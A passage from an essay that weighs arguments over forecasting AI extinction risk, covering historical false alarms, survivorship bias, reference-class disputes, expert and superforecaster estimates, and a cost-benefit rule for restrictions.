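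Landau-Taylor gives the most detailed version. After the First World War, politicians and writers expected the next war to destroy civilization. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilization. Bombers did attack Europe in the Second World War, but the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, pollution and global warming.

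He finds the same pattern each time. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound. Then some of them vividly describe how it could happen within a decade or two, using weaker assumptions. Journalists and activists drop the caveats. After 20 or 30 years without an apocalypse, people lose interest. He thinks the mistake is to conclude that something will happen soon because it is possible in principle.

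Landau-Taylor's criticism applies well to forecasts with dates, such as Ehrlich's. It applies less well to Yudkowsky and Soares, who decline to give a date, although that also means no event can prove them wrong on timing. He counts smog, dirty rivers and damage to the ozone layer as problems that industry proved able to solve. But he also notes that most wealthy countries required industry to clean up in the 1970s, and it took a treaty to phase out CFCs. People had to believe those warnings before they acted, so the cases are evidence for listening to warnings as much as for ignoring them. Landau-Taylor accepts that the pattern can't settle whether any one prediction is right, and says people should evaluate each on its technical merits.

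Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee, and in 2024 Alexander asked what such a comparison could prove. One false alarm shows that alarms can be false, which hardly anyone denies. A longer list might support a rule of thumb that most alarms are false, but people can also list neglected dangers, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. The skeptic therefore has to show that false alarms are more common, and nobody has counted either. A list could also serve as a sample of past alarms, but only if its author didn't go looking for false ones. Alexander admitted that his own side makes the same kind of argument when it cites Rutherford's "moonshine".

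Even an unbiased sample of past warnings would prove less than skeptics might expect. Suppose such a sample contained 20 warnings about the end of civilization, and all 20 were false. If a fixed share of such warnings came true, that share could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 false alarms in a row.

In October 2025 the blogger algon33 answered the argument in *The doomers were right*, which claims that the warning in each of the usual examples came true, at least in part. According to the post, machines put textile workers out of work, coffee houses fostered revolutions, and books made people value memorization less. The blogger concedes that the people who gave the warnings got many details wrong and that the benefits outweighed the harms.

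The blogger titotal, who also wrote *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, replied that these examples were cherry-picked, noting that people had predicted the Rapture just the month before and dozens of times earlier. Skeptics, titotal added, accept that technology can do harm but claim that people tend to overestimate new threats, and only unbiased data could test that claim. This seems right. The loss of weaving jobs, though a real harm, is also very different from human extinction. If critics of a technology are often right about moderate harms and wrong about total ruin, their record gives little support to a forecast of total ruin.

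Proponents select cases too. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) lists thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong and matches each to historical cases in which something similar did serious harm. When a reader suggested adding cases in which people defended themselves successfully, Miller agreed that this would have made the essay stronger.

### Catastrophes with no survivors

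No list of past alarms can include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write the list. Suppose humanity makes 100 dangerous inventions, each with a 5% chance of causing extinction. Its chance of surviving all of them would be only 0.6%. But if it did, people would look back on 100 false alarms, just as they would if the inventions had been harmless.

Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and survives because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that its inventions were not very dangerous.

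The problem also affects only disasters that leave nobody alive. Survivors can remember a war or a plague that killed a third of the population, so if inventions often came close to killing everyone, history should contain many partial disasters caused by technology. The record is therefore informative about dangers that come in many sizes, as asteroids do, but much less informative about a danger that either kills everyone or does little harm, which is how some proponents think of superintelligent AI. Even for that kind of danger, the missing cases only remove a reason for reassurance and are not evidence that the risk is high.

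### The dispute over a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and that all three fail for extinction by AI. She can use past cases, but the ones researchers have tried, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, are no basis for estimating how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. She can calculate the probability from a tested theory, as is possible for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory for AI. Or she can give her own judgment, but judgments vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said close to zero.

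A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't settle whom to believe about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. On their assumptions, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the first was better. That figure depends on the two forecasters answering different questions, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, fewer than a thousand would be enough. Such a test is possible for rare events like large earthquakes or bank failures, but it wouldn't show that skill at forecasting them carries over to AI, which is the more serious difficulty.

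Alexander agrees that there is no obvious reference class, but denies that this makes the risk small. In his reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, he imagines astronomers seeing a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The lack of a base rate for alien starships would not comfort anyone. For AI, a skeptic can argue that none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming killed everyone, which gives a base rate of about 0%. Alexander answers that a more intelligent successor species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, which gives a base rate of about 100%. People on the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis" and recommend avoiding it.

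Both base rates depend on a doubtful comparison. The first is based on inventions, most of which lack the feature that worries proponents, the pursuit of goals. The second treats AI systems as a species that competes with humans for the same resources, although people choose what to build and train. It also covers millions of years of evolution, a period for which there is little evidence.

Cowen argued that nobody could foresee the effects of printing or fossil fuels, and that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities. Alexander objects that counting possibilities can't establish a probability, because a clever person can always invent more of them. But his own rule, that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance, has a similar flaw. If the three possibilities are that AI kills everyone, makes everyone rich, or changes little, someone who knows nothing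 about them can't give each one 50%, because the total would be 150%. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't justify a low or a high probability of extinction.

*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about what happens by default. In its example, Bob thinks Alice's high estimate of AI risk is overconfident because people are bad at predicting new technology, but the two are equally uncertain about the future. If AI goes well unless something specific goes wrong, doubts about Alice's story should lower the estimate, but if it goes badly unless researchers solve a hard problem in time, doubts about their plans should raise it. Someone crossing a minefield has little reason to feel safer because they don't know where the mines are. Both sides therefore have to argue for their choice of default, which requires a causal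 account of how AI systems come to have their goals.

### Facts, reference classes and costs

Some of these disputes would end if people had better information. Others would continue even if everyone agreed about what happened.

| Question in dispute | What kind of dispute it is | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did clean rivers and a recovering ozone layer follow from the warnings? | Facts of the episode | Records of why governments passed the rules |
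| How long will institutions delay AI's effects on jobs? | Facts not yet known | Hiring, pay and the use of AI in licensed work |
| Was COVID-19 unprecedented or one more epidemic? | Reference class | Agreement on which features matter, made before seeing the results |
| Is advanced AI more like an invention or a rival species? | Reference class | Evidence about the goals of trained systems |
| Was it wrong to compare AI with a pandemic? | Cost of alarm | Evidence of how readers and legislators reacted |
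| Who has to prove their case? | Cost of alarm against cost of delay | Partly a choice of values |

Sandberg disagrees most clearly with Narayanan and Kapoor on the last question, who bears the burden of proof. Sandberg puts it on whichever side would do more damage by being wrong, which he thinks is the people who assume AI is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who call for restrictions, because they think a government should not limit people's freedom based on a guess. They decline to examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk, since nobody uses low estimates to justify such limits.

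A simple calculation shows where the probability matters. If a restriction costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost L, it is worth having when the probability p satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{fL}$$

If the restriction cost $1 trillion and halved the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe, it would be worth having as long as the risk without it was above 2%. It would be justified at the AI experts' median of 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%, so the right policy in this case depends on which forecast is more accurate.

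The two sides also disagree about the other terms. Some proponents count all the people who might ever live, which makes L so large that almost any probability is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of heaven justifies believing in God. They also think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which would make f negative. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of that if the future is as uncertain as they say. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the same reader asked whether those policies should also work if the risk is high.

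False alarms harm proponents too. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who announced human-level AI was near wanted to slow the technology down but sped it up instead. Landau-Taylor similarly writes that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to create AI companies. If that is right, a warning can be partly self-fulfilling, because investors and engineers learn from it that the technology is worth having.

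Zucker argues that experts will warn too rarely. Someone who warns of an unlikely disaster loses credibility in the short term, even if the warning is right, because nobody wants to second-guess the experts, whereas everyone shares the harm if society misjudges the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI forecasters are instead biased toward high estimates of risk, because people who expect AI to be powerful are more likely to join the field, and some use a high estimate to show their commitment. Both pressures probably exist, and they may affect different people. For example, a health official in 2020 risked ridicule for sounding alarmed, while a researcher in a community that already expects disaster may risk more by sounding calm.
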